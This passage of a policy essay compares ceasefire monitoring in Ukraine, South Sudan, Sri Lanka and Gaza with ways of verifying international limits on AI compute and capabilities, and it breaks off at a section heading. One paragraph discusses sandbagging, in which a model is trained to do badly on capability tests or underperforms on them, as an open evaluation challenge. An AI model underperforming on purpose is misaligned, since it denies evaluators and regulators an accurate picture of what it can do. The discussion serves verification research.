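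| Small mission from acceptable states | Sri Lanka, 2002–2008 | About 60 monitors from five Nordic countries | Either party, by ending the ceasefire |
| Mechanism led by a guarantor | Gaza, since August 2026 | The Board of Peace, a body chaired by the US president | The United States; in practice also Israel, which controls most access |

The OSCE takes decisions by consensus, so both Ukraine and Russia had to approve its Ukraine mission in March 2014. The monitors included Russians and Americans, and this wide membership made their reports hard to dismiss as one country's propaganda. But the consensus rule also gave Russia, which denied being a party to the war, a veto over every renewal. Russia never let the monitors into Crimea. In March 2022, five weeks after its full-scale invasion, it blocked the next renewal and the mission closed.

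After civil war broke out in South Sudan in 2013, IGAD, a bloc of East African states, set up a monitoring mission there. Its teams included officers from the government and the opposition. On a joint team, both sides see the evidence at the same moment, and a party's officer can telephone a commander who would ignore a foreigner. But that officer can also warn a unit that a patrol is coming, or argue over every line of the report. An opposition officer also needs the government to guarantee their safety before visiting one of its garrisons.

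Aly Verjee advised the IGAD mediators and then helped set up the commission that oversaw the monitors. In *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025), he recalls intransigent parties and allegations of misconduct. The government expelled him a few months before the peace agreement collapsed in 2016, and he argues that failings in the monitoring contributed to the collapse. He also interviewed people involved in monitoring in South Sudan, Kosovo, Sri Lanka and Ukraine, and found that monitoring can provoke armed groups as well as restrain them, partly because they resist being watched.

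A new agreement in 2018 renamed the monitoring body and gave it wider powers of verification. In June 2026 its chair, Teshome Anagawe Ayana, reported killings of civilians and clashes between government and opposition forces, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire monitors urge trust-building to implement security pact in South Sudan* (2026). The body also asked the parties to report their own troop movements promptly, so twelve years after the first mission, monitors still relied on the parties for this information.

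Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers chose a lighter arrangement in 2002. Norway, which had mediated their ceasefire, appointed the head of a small monitoring mission, and the other Nordic countries helped to staff it. Local committees had two members from each side and one foreign monitor. Both sides accepted the Nordic states because they had little at stake in Sri Lanka, but this also meant they had little to threaten or offer. Norway's double role was awkward too, since a mediator wants both sides to keep talking and a monitor may have to accuse one of them. In 2003 Sri Lanka's president asked Norway to replace the head of mission, whom she accused of favouring the Tigers.

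The mission's neutrality depended on decisions made elsewhere. In 2006 the European Union listed the Tigers as a terrorist organisation, and the Tigers demanded that monitors from EU countries leave. Sweden, Finland and Denmark withdrew their monitors, about two-thirds of the total. The government ended the ceasefire in January 2008, and the remaining monitors, from Norway and Iceland, went home.

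A small mission of this kind would be hard to staff for an AI restraint agreement. Buchanan and colleagues report that Western states and international organisations have become more reluctant to monitor ceasefires. Singapore or Switzerland might be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, but most countries with deep expertise in AI are US allies or depend on American or Chinese technology. Either government could pressure these countries, or stop accepting them as monitors after an unrelated dispute.

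### The Gaza monitoring mechanism

In its May report to the UN, the Board of Peace (2026) listed Egypt, Qatar, Türkiye and the United States as guarantors of the October 2025 ceasefire in Gaza between Israel and Hamas. The United States leads the monitoring and, as Israel's main ally and arms supplier, also has more power over Israel than the other guarantors do. A centre in Israel run by the US military monitored the ceasefire at first, but PeaceRep, a research group that studies peace agreements, reports that little had changed after two months.

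The Board of Peace, which President Trump chairs, then negotiated a roadmap for disarming Hamas and withdrawing Israeli troops. During the talks, Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's high representative for Gaza, told the Security Council that trust between the two sides was "below zero". According to the UN's published briefing, he said an "independent committee" would therefore confirm each step. The final text of 30 July, which the Center for Israel Education (2026) reproduces, provides for a committee that is not very independent of Washington. Its members would come from the guarantors, the Board itself and an international stabilisation force under an American commander. Israel and Hamas would have no seats. The committee would certify each phase and watch for violations through an "enhanced monitoring mechanism".

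The Yeshiva World's *GAZA OVERSIGHT* reports that Israel objected to a Turkish and Qatari role. It also cites an Israeli journalist's report that nobody had coordinated the committee with Israel beforehand. On 3 August the Board announced that Israel would withdraw only after Hamas had disarmed completely. This reversed terms Hamas had accepted days earlier, according to the International Crisis Group's *Hollow Promises* (2026). Israel still rejected the roadmap on 9 August.

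Even so, a monitoring mechanism began work within days. "Every verified violation will be addressed," Mladenov said. The Yeshiva World's *GAZA MONITORING*, which reported the launch on 12 August, did not identify the observers or say whether this was the mechanism in the roadmap. It reported that Washington was pressing Israel to stop targeted killings, and that senior Board officials believed Israel had largely done so. An Israeli drone strike had just ended several days of relative quiet.

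Two weeks after the launch, Ynet's *Trump’s top Gaza official warns Israeli strikes could derail ceasefire* (2026) reported that Mladenov blamed continued Israeli attacks for delaying Hamas's disarmament, while Board officials accused both sides of violations. In November the Board warned the Security Council in a report that the ceasefire was at risk (Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026)). Israel was still carrying out near-daily strikes and Hamas was still attacking Israeli troops, according to The Irish Times' *Trump’s Board of Peace accuses Israel and Hamas* (2026). On 30 November Mladenov told the Council that Israel had only partly met its commitments, including the one to end military operations. The US ambassador also criticised Israel, but insisted that Hamas disarm without conditions (The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*).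 Prime Minister Netanyahu thanked Mladenov for his message and said Israel acted only for its security.

The mechanism has not replaced other parties' own judgements of the ceasefire either. The Israeli army had been keeping its own count and recorded 32 violations between 10 and 31 July, according to Long War Journal's *Board of Peace announces Hamas disarmament agreement* (2026). Egypt, Qatar and Türkiye condemned Israeli violations without the United States on 3 August, in the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement Issued by the Mediators* (2026). They did so again on 20 August, after the mechanism had started.

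This is a poor record, though nobody knows how many strikes there would have been without the mechanism. The few quiet days in August are weak evidence that American pressure can restrain Israel. *Hollow Promises* accuses Washington of condoning Israeli violations, which suggests that the US government had leverage but often chose not to use it. Hamas saw the Board rewrite an agreed text after one meeting with Netanyahu, so it has little reason to trust the Board to certify Israel's compliance fairly.

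### When a biased observer is more believable

*Which Side Are You On?* (2003), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, makes the best-known argument for biased mediators. Suppose a mediator tells a government that the rebels will fight unless it offers them more. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will say this whether or not it is true, because a better offer always makes war less likely, so the government learns nothing from the warning. But a mediator who shares the government's interests would want it to hold firm if the rebels were bluffing. When that mediator gives the same warning, the government has good reason to believe it.

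Part of this also applies to monitors. A monitor who wants above all to save the ceasefire may play down violations, which makes its reassurances less credible even if it favours neither side. However, Kydd's mediator can offer only its word, while a monitor can produce photographs, measurements or broken seals for others to check, and its sympathies matter less when that evidence is strong. A monitor also has several audiences at once, and if it is friendly to one party, the other will find it unconvincing. In a 2006 article on building trust, which is closer to a monitor's work, Kydd was more favourable to mediators without a strong bias.

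A hypothetical example shows how much the direction of a report matters. A third country is deciding whether to join sanctions over a suspected breach of an AI agreement, and it puts the chance of a breach at 20%. In the table below, the first two columns of percentages are assumptions about how three observers behave, and the last two follow from Bayes' rule.

| Observer | Reports a breach if there was one | Reports a breach if there was none | Chance of a breach after an accusation | Chance of a breach after an all-clear |
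|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally of the accused state | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |
| Neutral body | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Rival of the accused state | 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |

An accusation from the ally is the most convincing, but the ally reports only half as many real breaches as the neutral body. The rival makes so many false charges that its accusations are nearly useless, but its all-clear is the most reassuring. The neutral body's accusations and all-clears are both useful, though neither is the most convincing of the three.

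By this reasoning, the Board of Peace's criticism of Israel in November deserves more weight than its officials' belief in August that Israel was largely complying. Its criticism of Hamas deserves less weight, unless the Board publishes evidence that others can check.

International inspectorates have the technical authority to be believed but little power of their own to act on a violation. Wasil gives the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which suspended some of Syria's rights as a member in 2021. Stronger action needed the UN Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had more success when it found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, because the Security Council then imposed sanctions, which led to negotiations. In both cases the major powers decided what consequences the finding had. This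 problem would be most severe for an inspectorate that reported a violation by the United States or China, since each has a veto in the Security Council.

### Who inspects under arms control treaties

States that agree to limit weapons have often done without neutral observers. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. They distinguished three kinds of inspector: officials of the other parties, staff of a new organisation that the treaty creates, and staff borrowed from an existing organisation. They called the last two kinds institutional inspectors.

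In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used institutional inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties among several states, the institutional share was 47.4%. If each of the 99 mechanisms belongs to one of these two groups, the percentages are consistent only with 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 with institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 with institutional inspectors. So even in multilateral treaties, slightly more than half of the mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors.

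These figures describe what states agreed to and don't measure whether it worked. The 99 mechanisms are not independent choices, because one treaty can contain several and the same two governments negotiated many of the bilateral ones. Still, the pattern makes sense, because two governments can manage an exchange of inspectors but a hundred cannot easily all inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

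Their example of mutual inspection is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the trucks leaving it for banned missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government relied on its own employees, who had no motive to reassure it falsely. This put Kydd's argument into practice, since the two sides did not need to find an observer they both believed.

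### Mutual inspection between the United States and China

The United States and China could begin mutual inspections under a compute limit before anyone had built an international organisation. Both have technical experts and intelligence services able to check what inspectors report. Each side could also respond immediately to obstruction. If China kept American inspectors out of a data centre, the United States could suspend a comparable Chinese visit without waiting for a vote.

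Some bilateral arms treaties forbid interference with national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites. All ten such clauses in the Uppsala data are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. The two governments could make similar promises about satellite observation of data centres while still arguing over what inspectors could see indoors.

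The main objection to mutual inspection is that it gives a rival's experts access to places full of valuable secrets. The risk of theft could be greater with AI than with missiles, because AI inspectors might need to examine records or software inside the building, while missile inspectors could do part of their job from outside the factory gate.

A neutral body could reduce that risk by examining sensitive material and telling the other government only whether the limit had been kept. It could also help settle disagreements between the governments about what their inspectors had seen. Third countries matter too, because companies can rent chips in data centres abroad, and they would be more likely to believe a neutral body than to believe either rival. Institutional inspectors are also better equipped to keep watch between visits. In the Uppsala data, they use remote monitoring, such as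 cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of mutual inspectors.

Argentina and Brazil have combined the two approaches since 1991. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentina's nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors visit Brazil's, under a joint agency, and the IAEA also does its own checks. The precedent is encouraging but easy to overstate, because relations between the two countries had improved greatly before they agreed to it. For AI, the United States and China could begin with mutual visits and a neutral chair for their joint commission, then add a larger inspectorate if other countries joined.

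Andersson Sundén and colleagues are more sceptical of a bilateral start. They argue that bilateral exchanges will not be enough for a technology developed in many countries, and propose a new organisation that would monitor continuously and inspect sites to follow up anything unusual. Some inspections would start automatically when the monitoring data looked wrong, because states have tended not to request challenge inspections against a suspected violator with a powerful patron. For AI, small states would be reluctant to accuse the United States or China, though the two would probably be quick to accuse each other. Automatic inspections would therefore be most useful once the agreement had many members.

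### Finding inspectors and getting them through the door

AI inspectors would need skills that companies pay highly for, whoever sends them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, so it keeps losing experienced staff. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would lose people just as they became most useful, often to the companies they had inspected.

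Money could solve part of this. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, roughly what the OSCE spent annually on its Ukraine mission. Independence would be harder to ensure. Many of the people who understand the largest training runs work for the companies that conduct them, own shares in those companies or hope to return to them. Governments could lend their own experts, but then the staff of a neutral body would depend on one of the parties for their careers. Longer contracts and a waiting period before inspectors take industry jobs would help, but would make recruitment even harder.

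Trade secrets create a different difficulty. Chemical weapons inspectors work under rules of "managed access", which let a plant cover equipment or remove papers unrelated to the inspection. Deciding what is unrelated is harder in AI, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. How much companies have to reveal also depends partly on the type of limit. A limit on the number of chips would let a company hide almost everything about its software, while a limit on capabilities would require inspectors to test the systems themselves.

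Inspectors would also depend on company staff to find records, explain unfamiliar systems and run tests. A company could delay this help or give it selectively. Inspectors who need the company's goodwill for the next visit have some reason to be lenient, so their criticism would be more credible than their reassurance.

Treaty inspectors would need the right to choose which records they saw, because a company or government that picked the records could leave out the ones that mattered. They would also need a way to justify a finding to the other side without revealing the secrets behind it. Otherwise a government accused of cheating could dismiss the finding, and its rival would have to decide whether to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see.

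## What observers can detect on a front line and in a data centre

Even inspectors whom both sides trust can report only what they detect. The OSCE mission in Ukraine is a good case for studying detection because it published its findings almost daily for years. It also used drones, cameras, satellite images and acoustic sensors more than any earlier ceasefire mission, according to Verjee and Sticher's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, but the ceasefire still failed.

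### The OSCE mission's record in Donbas

The OSCE's *Status Report* (2021) counted 1,313 mission staff that September. They included 701 monitors from 44 countries, about 550 of whom worked in eastern Ukraine, where government forces faced Russian-backed separatists. In 2016, by the OSCE's count, monitors went on 26,956 patrols, about 74 a day, and recorded 320,130 ceasefire violations.

The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 also required both sides to withdraw heavy weapons behind agreed lines. Monitors looked for weapons that were too close to the front and visited storage sites to check that withdrawn weapons were still there. A weapon missing from storage showed only that someone had moved it, so monitors needed both checks. In 2016 they found weapons in forbidden places 3,099 times.

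The mission considered night patrols too dangerous, so it could not see what was happening for much of each 24 hours. *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) describes how equipment filled part of this gap. By 2019 the mission had more than 50 short- and mid-range drones, several long-range drones with infrared sensors, and 24 ground cameras at crossing points and places where fighting was common. It also tried acoustic sensors, without clear success.

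From July to September 2019, long-range drones accounted for 44% of the sightings of forbidden weapons, patrols for 34%, small drones for 14%, and satellite or aerial images for 7%. The mission recorded more than 50,000 ceasefire violations in those three months, about 60% of them at night and mostly with technical equipment. In 2018 a long-range drone filmed vehicles entering and leaving Ukraine on an unpaved road near the Russian border, where there was no crossing post. A daytime patrol would have been very unlikely to see them.

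The armed forces on the ground responded by attacking the equipment. They shot at or jammed the early drones almost twice a week. Losses and a contract dispute grounded the long-range drones for more than 18 months, and the mission lost three more in the six months to April 2019. The mission also accused separatists in Luhansk of blinding a camera with a laser. The *Status Report* counted 107 cases of probable jamming and 12 of small-arms fire at drones in two weeks of 2021.

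Patrols were also easy to block. Monitors in Ukraine met 1,950 restrictions on their movement in 2016 and almost 850 in 2020, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021). The fall doesn't prove that access improved, because monitors who stop trying a closed road record no refusals there. Giardullo and colleagues report that 92% of the restrictions in mid-2019 were in areas outside government control, where the mission also found 80% of the forbidden weapons.

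By 2021 separatist fighters were blocking patrols at so many points that the OSCE (2021) said the fighters were "effectively preventing" the mission's work. That December an OSCE daily report listed a heavy weapons storage area among the places where monitors had faced restrictions.

### Why a count of explosions is a poor measure

The mission's best-known figure was its total of ceasefire violations, which counted a burst of rifle fire the same as the explosion of a heavy shell. Violations involving weapons that the Minsk agreements had banned from the area were probably a better guide to the danger than the rest. In November 2017 Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head, said it had recorded more than 325,000 violations so far that year, of which almost 27,000, or about 8%, involved banned weapons (Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records 27,000 ceasefire violations caused by proscribed weapons*).

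Some violations were not aimed at anyone. The daily report for 1 December 2021 listed 271 violations, most of them in three areas. Ukrinform's *OSCE records over 270 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine on Dec 1* (2021) reported that the mission judged the firing in two of those areas to have come from training exercises. The mission was right to count the exercises because they broke a 2016 decision by the negotiators, but a reader who saw only the total could have mistaken them for an attack.

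The count also depends on how much the observers can see. A new camera raises it and a blocked patrol lowers it, even if the fighting hasn't changed. Quiet violations barely affect it. Suppose two units exchange 300 rifle shots one night while, further along the line, one side quietly moves six howitzers within range of a town. The shots add 300 to the count, but the howitzers add nothing, and neither would a unit that crept forward into an empty village.

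Counts are more useful for following a trend, as long as the observers and their equipment stay roughly the same. The mission recorded 299,633 violations in 2019 and 134,767 in 2020, according to the Kyiv Post. The daily average in 2020 fell from 623 to 33 after 27 July, when the two sides put additional ceasefire measures into effect. No plausible change in cameras or patrols could explain so large a drop.

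### Why better detection did not bring compliance

The mission could detect violations about as well in June 2020 as in August. The parties had agreed on new measures in between, so their decisions probably explain the drop in violations better than the monitoring does. But by December 2021 there were about five times as many violations a day as a year earlier, according to Ukrinform's *Five times more ceasefire violations recorded this month compared to December 2020* (2021). Russia launched its full-scale invasion two months later.

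Verjee and Sticher conclude that the mission's data did little to improve compliance because violators faced few or no consequences. They also blame the mission's policy of not naming the party responsible, as does Verjee (2022) in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*. In the simple model of compliance, drones may have doubled *p*, the chance of detection, but that has little effect if *L*, the loss that follows detection, is close to zero.

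The parties could also lower *p* again by jamming drones and closing roads. Nobody knows how many violations there would have been without the drones and cameras. *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (2023), a review of the wider research, found that scholars knew little about when such technology helps and disagreed about its effects.

Monitoring did work on a smaller scale when both sides wanted the same thing. In the first eight months of 2021, the mission arranged and monitored local ceasefires that let engineers repair or maintain 75 sites, which supplied about five million people with water, power, gas or mobile service. Each side needed the repairs, so neither had much to gain from shooting at the engineers.

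A future ceasefire line in Ukraine could be more than 1,000 kilometres long, and GCSP's *Enabling Peace* (2026) argues that technology could reduce the number of monitors needed to cover it. Verjee and Sticher want a new mission to use its equipment on the violations that matter most rather than try to follow every shot. Similarly, negotiators of AI limits should decide which breaches would be dangerous before they choose what to measure. Otherwise, inspectors may end up with precise figures on whatever is easiest to record.

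### Six ways to check a limit on AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, describes two main tasks for inspectors of an AI limit. They would check that declared computing work was what the developer said it was, and they would look for undeclared work, which could take place in a hidden data centre or during unexplained hours at a known one.

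The methods differ in how much help they need from the state under inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups them into those that need little or no access, those that need the state's permission, and those that depend on rules about the chips themselves. The table compares six common proposals.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
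|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | Who acquired chips and where they should be | Smuggled or unregistered chips; what any chip is computing | Low to moderate | Basic checks within about a year |
| Satellite and power data | Large buildings, cooling and electricity supply | Small or disguised sites; the work inside | Low | Usable now, but little tested against concealment |
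| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites; most of what the software does | High | Almost immediate, with consent |
| Checks on declared workloads | Whether records match the work done | Work left out of the records | High, unless a trusted facility protects secrets | Needs development |
| Hardware mechanisms | Activity on chips, traffic between them or power use | Chips without the devices; successful tampering | Moderate to high | Mostly years away |
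| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and the reasons for them | Projects known to a few loyal people | Moderate | Ready, but of uncertain value |

A register would record each advanced chip's path from the factory to its owner and every later sale or move. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, which they expect to be less reliable. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

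Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the United States could start these within about a year, with officials, exporters or accredited auditors doing the checking. But their proposals are for export controls, where the seller can refuse to supply a buyer who won't cooperate. The United States doesn't have that leverage over chips that China makes for itself.

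A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from several servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives the chip's answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The answer carries a digital signature made with a secret key inside the chip. If someone extracts the key, a different machine can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a well-resourced state.

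Satellites and power monitoring work best on very large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a figure of about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips for a facility that outsiders can detect. It says that this figure rests on a single analysis and doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. A site of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 290 days, at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier. It would use roughly 14 megawatts if each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, drew 1.4 kilowatts. More efficient chips would need less power for the same run, so power readings that can reveal such a site today might not do so in a few years.

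Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras to check that no chips leave the building. MIRI's *Summary* compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties and says it could begin almost immediately. Such inspections work only at sites that the host has declared and opens, as with visits to a weapons store in Donbas.

**Workload checks.** A data centre would keep records of its computing jobs, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted. They would then add up the hours the recorded jobs took to see whether enough time remained for a forbidden run. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Rerunning the sample would let a rival rely on a company's own records.

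A site with 10,000 H100 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, about 4.4 million are left unexplained. A run of 10²⁶ calculations needs about 70 million, so a developer could not hide one in a single site's unexplained hours. Sixteen such sites would have enough, if the developer could make them work together. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in training across several sites to make this kind of check harder, and think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

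They are more hopeful about limiting how fast data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. Chips that answer users in text exchange little data with the outside, while chips that share a large training run must keep sending each other updates to the model. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code. But the limit would also slow down permitted training and other work that needs fast connections.

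Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of hardware mechanism. Features built into a chip could record what it runs, network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use to compare with the declared work. Built-in features might leave the smallest margin of error, but each government would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Taps and sensors are separate devices that both sides could examine, and some could be used with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of how it used its computing power. Someone would still have to analyse that evidence to decide whether the work was permitted.

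An engineer may know about a hidden project that no sensor covers. Interviewers can ask several employees the same question and look for inconsistent answers, and a whistleblower programme can offer protection and rewards. Neither method needs new technology. But an employee in an authoritarian state, or in a secret military programme anywhere, could face prison for talking to a foreign inspector. Employees can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so inspectors need other evidence to support an accusation.

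### Where the reports disagree

The reports disagree most about what can be verified now. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their main scheme needs special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but say that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon".

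Much of this gap comes from different political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are alarmed enough to let inspectors in, and that physical access can make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover that work too. Harack and colleagues' assumptions look closer to present conditions, since Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk, though a severe AI accident could change those conditions quickly.

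RAND and MIRI also disagree about human sources. Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues (RAND) call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Neither report tests the question, but RAND's caution seems wiser where a state can choose and watch its staff.

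Timetables for hardware are uncertain as well. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart of MIRI estimated that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that hardware methods would probably remain possible to circumvent until research advanced substantially. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers published in November 2026, still calls for more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry. It divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and treats them as complementary. RAND makes the stronger claim that each of its six layers of verification could establish compliance alone if fully built.

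The reports are not independent of each other, so their agreement deserves less weight. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford and RAND reports. No one has tried a complete system against a state determined to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges that evaders could use detailed published methods as a guide.

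### How ten weak inspections add up

Repeated inspections can have a good chance of finding a hidden breach even if each one is likely to miss it. Suppose each inspection has a 20% chance of finding the breach, independent of the others. The chance that ten inspections all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 89%.

The assumption that observations are independent is hard to meet. Ten daylight patrols in Donbas were no better than one at seeing something that happened only at night. Ten data centre visits would share a similar blind spot if inspectors chose every site from the same incomplete list.

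Suppose this kind of inspection cannot detect half of all possible breaches, and each visit has a 40% chance of detecting a breach from the other half. A single inspection still has a 20% chance of detecting a breach, but ten inspections have a chance of only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 50%. The table varies the share of undetectable breaches while keeping the chance for one inspection at 20%.

| Share of breaches out of reach | 1 inspection | 5 inspections | 10 inspections | 50 inspections |
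|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 61% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A government that looked only at the success rate of single inspections could not tell these rows apart, so it would not know how much a clean record should reassure it. If it had put the chance of a breach at 20% beforehand, then, assuming no false alarms, ten clean inspections should lower its estimate to about 3% in the first row but only to 11% in the third.

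More inspections also produce more false alarms. If each inspection of an honest site has a 2% chance of producing one, ten inspections have an 18% chance of producing at least one. Inspectors who visit more often therefore need a better way to resolve doubtful findings.

Adding a different method usually helps more than repeating the same one. Drones found weapons that patrols could not reach, and an employee might reveal a building missing from the inspectors' list. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", and having six is much more useful if that is true.

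The number of people who know about a violation also affects how likely it is to be reported. If 200 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 employees, the chance is 18%. Fear of punishment would discourage all of them at once, so the true chance could be much smaller. Whistleblowing may also become less reliable if AI systems take over more of the development work and fewer people need to know.

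### Guns are easier to judge than chips

A monitor who hears shelling near a ceasefire line has usually found a violation, even if it is hard to say who fired. But an inspector would expect to find busy chips in a data centre, whether they are training a forbidden system, running a permitted one for customers or simulating the weather. All three produce heat and use a lot of electricity.

Large clusters are nevertheless easier to find than a mortar team, which can fire from a wood and leave within minutes. The 29,000 H100 chips needed to complete the 10²⁶ run in 100 days would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each and use about 40 megawatts with cooling. The owner could not easily move them to another building when an inspector asked to visit. The owner might spread the work over many sites, but every extra site needs power, staff and connections, and adds another chance of discovery.

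The withdrawal of heavy weapons in Ukraine is therefore a better comparison for AI than the count of explosions. A howitzer inside the agreed line was a violation whatever its crew intended, so monitors only had to identify the gun and its location. An article in War on the Rocks considers a similar rule for AI, under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size, and any large run that was undeclared or unmonitored would be forbidden. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a secret run had a dangerous purpose, but they would still have to show that it was a training run above the limit, which is harder than identifying a howitzer.

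### Compute limits and capability thresholds

Inspectors can sometimes verify a compute limit without seeing any software, because the number of chips and the time available limit how much computation a developer can do. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 10,000 H100 chips running at peak speed can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days. If inspectors know that a developer had only those chips for only that long, they can rule out a training run of 10²⁶ calculations.

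A capability threshold has no such ceiling. If a system writes working code for a serious cyberattack, the tester knows that it can, but if it fails, the tester knows only that it failed on those attempts. Suppose a system succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 200 tries on average. It has a 22% chance of failing 300 tests in a row, but someone who could try 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

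The developer may also have trained the system to do badly on tests, or the system may underperform for reasons its developer didn't intend. Harack and colleagues list this problem, known as sandbagging, among the open challenges in testing models. Better instructions, extra tools or a little more training can also bring out abilities that the first test missed, so a pass in March may no longer hold in June, whereas the size of a completed training run stays the same.

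Inspectors must also know that they are testing the right system. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a protected part of a chip, which could confirm, without revealing the model's contents, that it is the same one the developer trained or released. They doubt that current chips are secure enough for this against a determined state. Even a perfect identity check would not improve the test itself, and MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

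A capability threshold addresses the danger more directly than a compute limit. A compute limit would forbid a harmless system that needed a lot of computing power to train and allow a dangerous one that needed little, which better training methods make more likely. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with either kind of rule does not show that the rule reduces the risk.

Negotiators could combine compute monitoring with model testing by requiring tests for any model trained above a set compute limit. Inspectors would use the number of chips and computing hours to decide which models to examine. The work would be manageable because they would not have to test every model in the country, but a dangerous model trained below the limit would not be tested.

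## From an incident to a published finding

After a ceasefire monitor hears an explosion at night, someone has to reach the site, check the monitor's account against other evidence, decide who caused the explosion and whether the agreement forbade it, and then choose whom to tell about the finding. Agreements seldom settle all of these steps in advance, and missions have handled them very differently.

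### Reaching the scene and checking the story

Monitors learn of incidents from their own patrols and equipment, from residents, and from each party's complaints about the other. The parties' complaints need the most care. Ukraine's military headquarters said it published information only about shelling of its own side's positions, according to Ukrinform's *SMM explains how it records ceasefire violations*. A monitor who relied on that information would have learned about only the other side's fire. In Sri Lanka, residents could also take complaints to the mission's district offices. This brought in more information, but the totals then depended partly on who dared to complain.

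The next step is getting access. The OSCE mission's mandate required monitors to report any restriction on their movement (quoted in Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland, 2021, *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*), but a refusal at a checkpoint did not establish what lay beyond it.

In August 2006 gunmen killed 17 local staff of the charity Action Against Hunger in Muttur, Sri Lanka, and the government kept ceasefire monitors away from the scene. The head of the monitoring mission ruled that government forces were responsible and treated the obstruction as a sign that the government had something to hide. The government rejected the ruling. Commanders also close roads because of mines or continuing fighting, so a refusal of access is, on its own, weak evidence of a particular crime.

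Monitors then look for corroboration. A former senior official of the OSCE mission told Verjee that the mission reported some events only if several sources confirmed them. The sources have to be independent. Two villagers who heard about a mortar strike from the same neighbour count as one source, while a crater and a hospital record are separate pieces of evidence.

A mission that reports daily has little time to corroborate claims. It can publish a count of explosions almost at once. In its daily report of 5 October 2016, the OSCE (2016) listed 78 explosions in the Donetsk region, compared with 76 in the previous period. Confirming that one of those explosions killed a particular civilian can take longer, because monitors might have to visit a hospital on the other side of a closed road.

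### Deciding what happened and who did it

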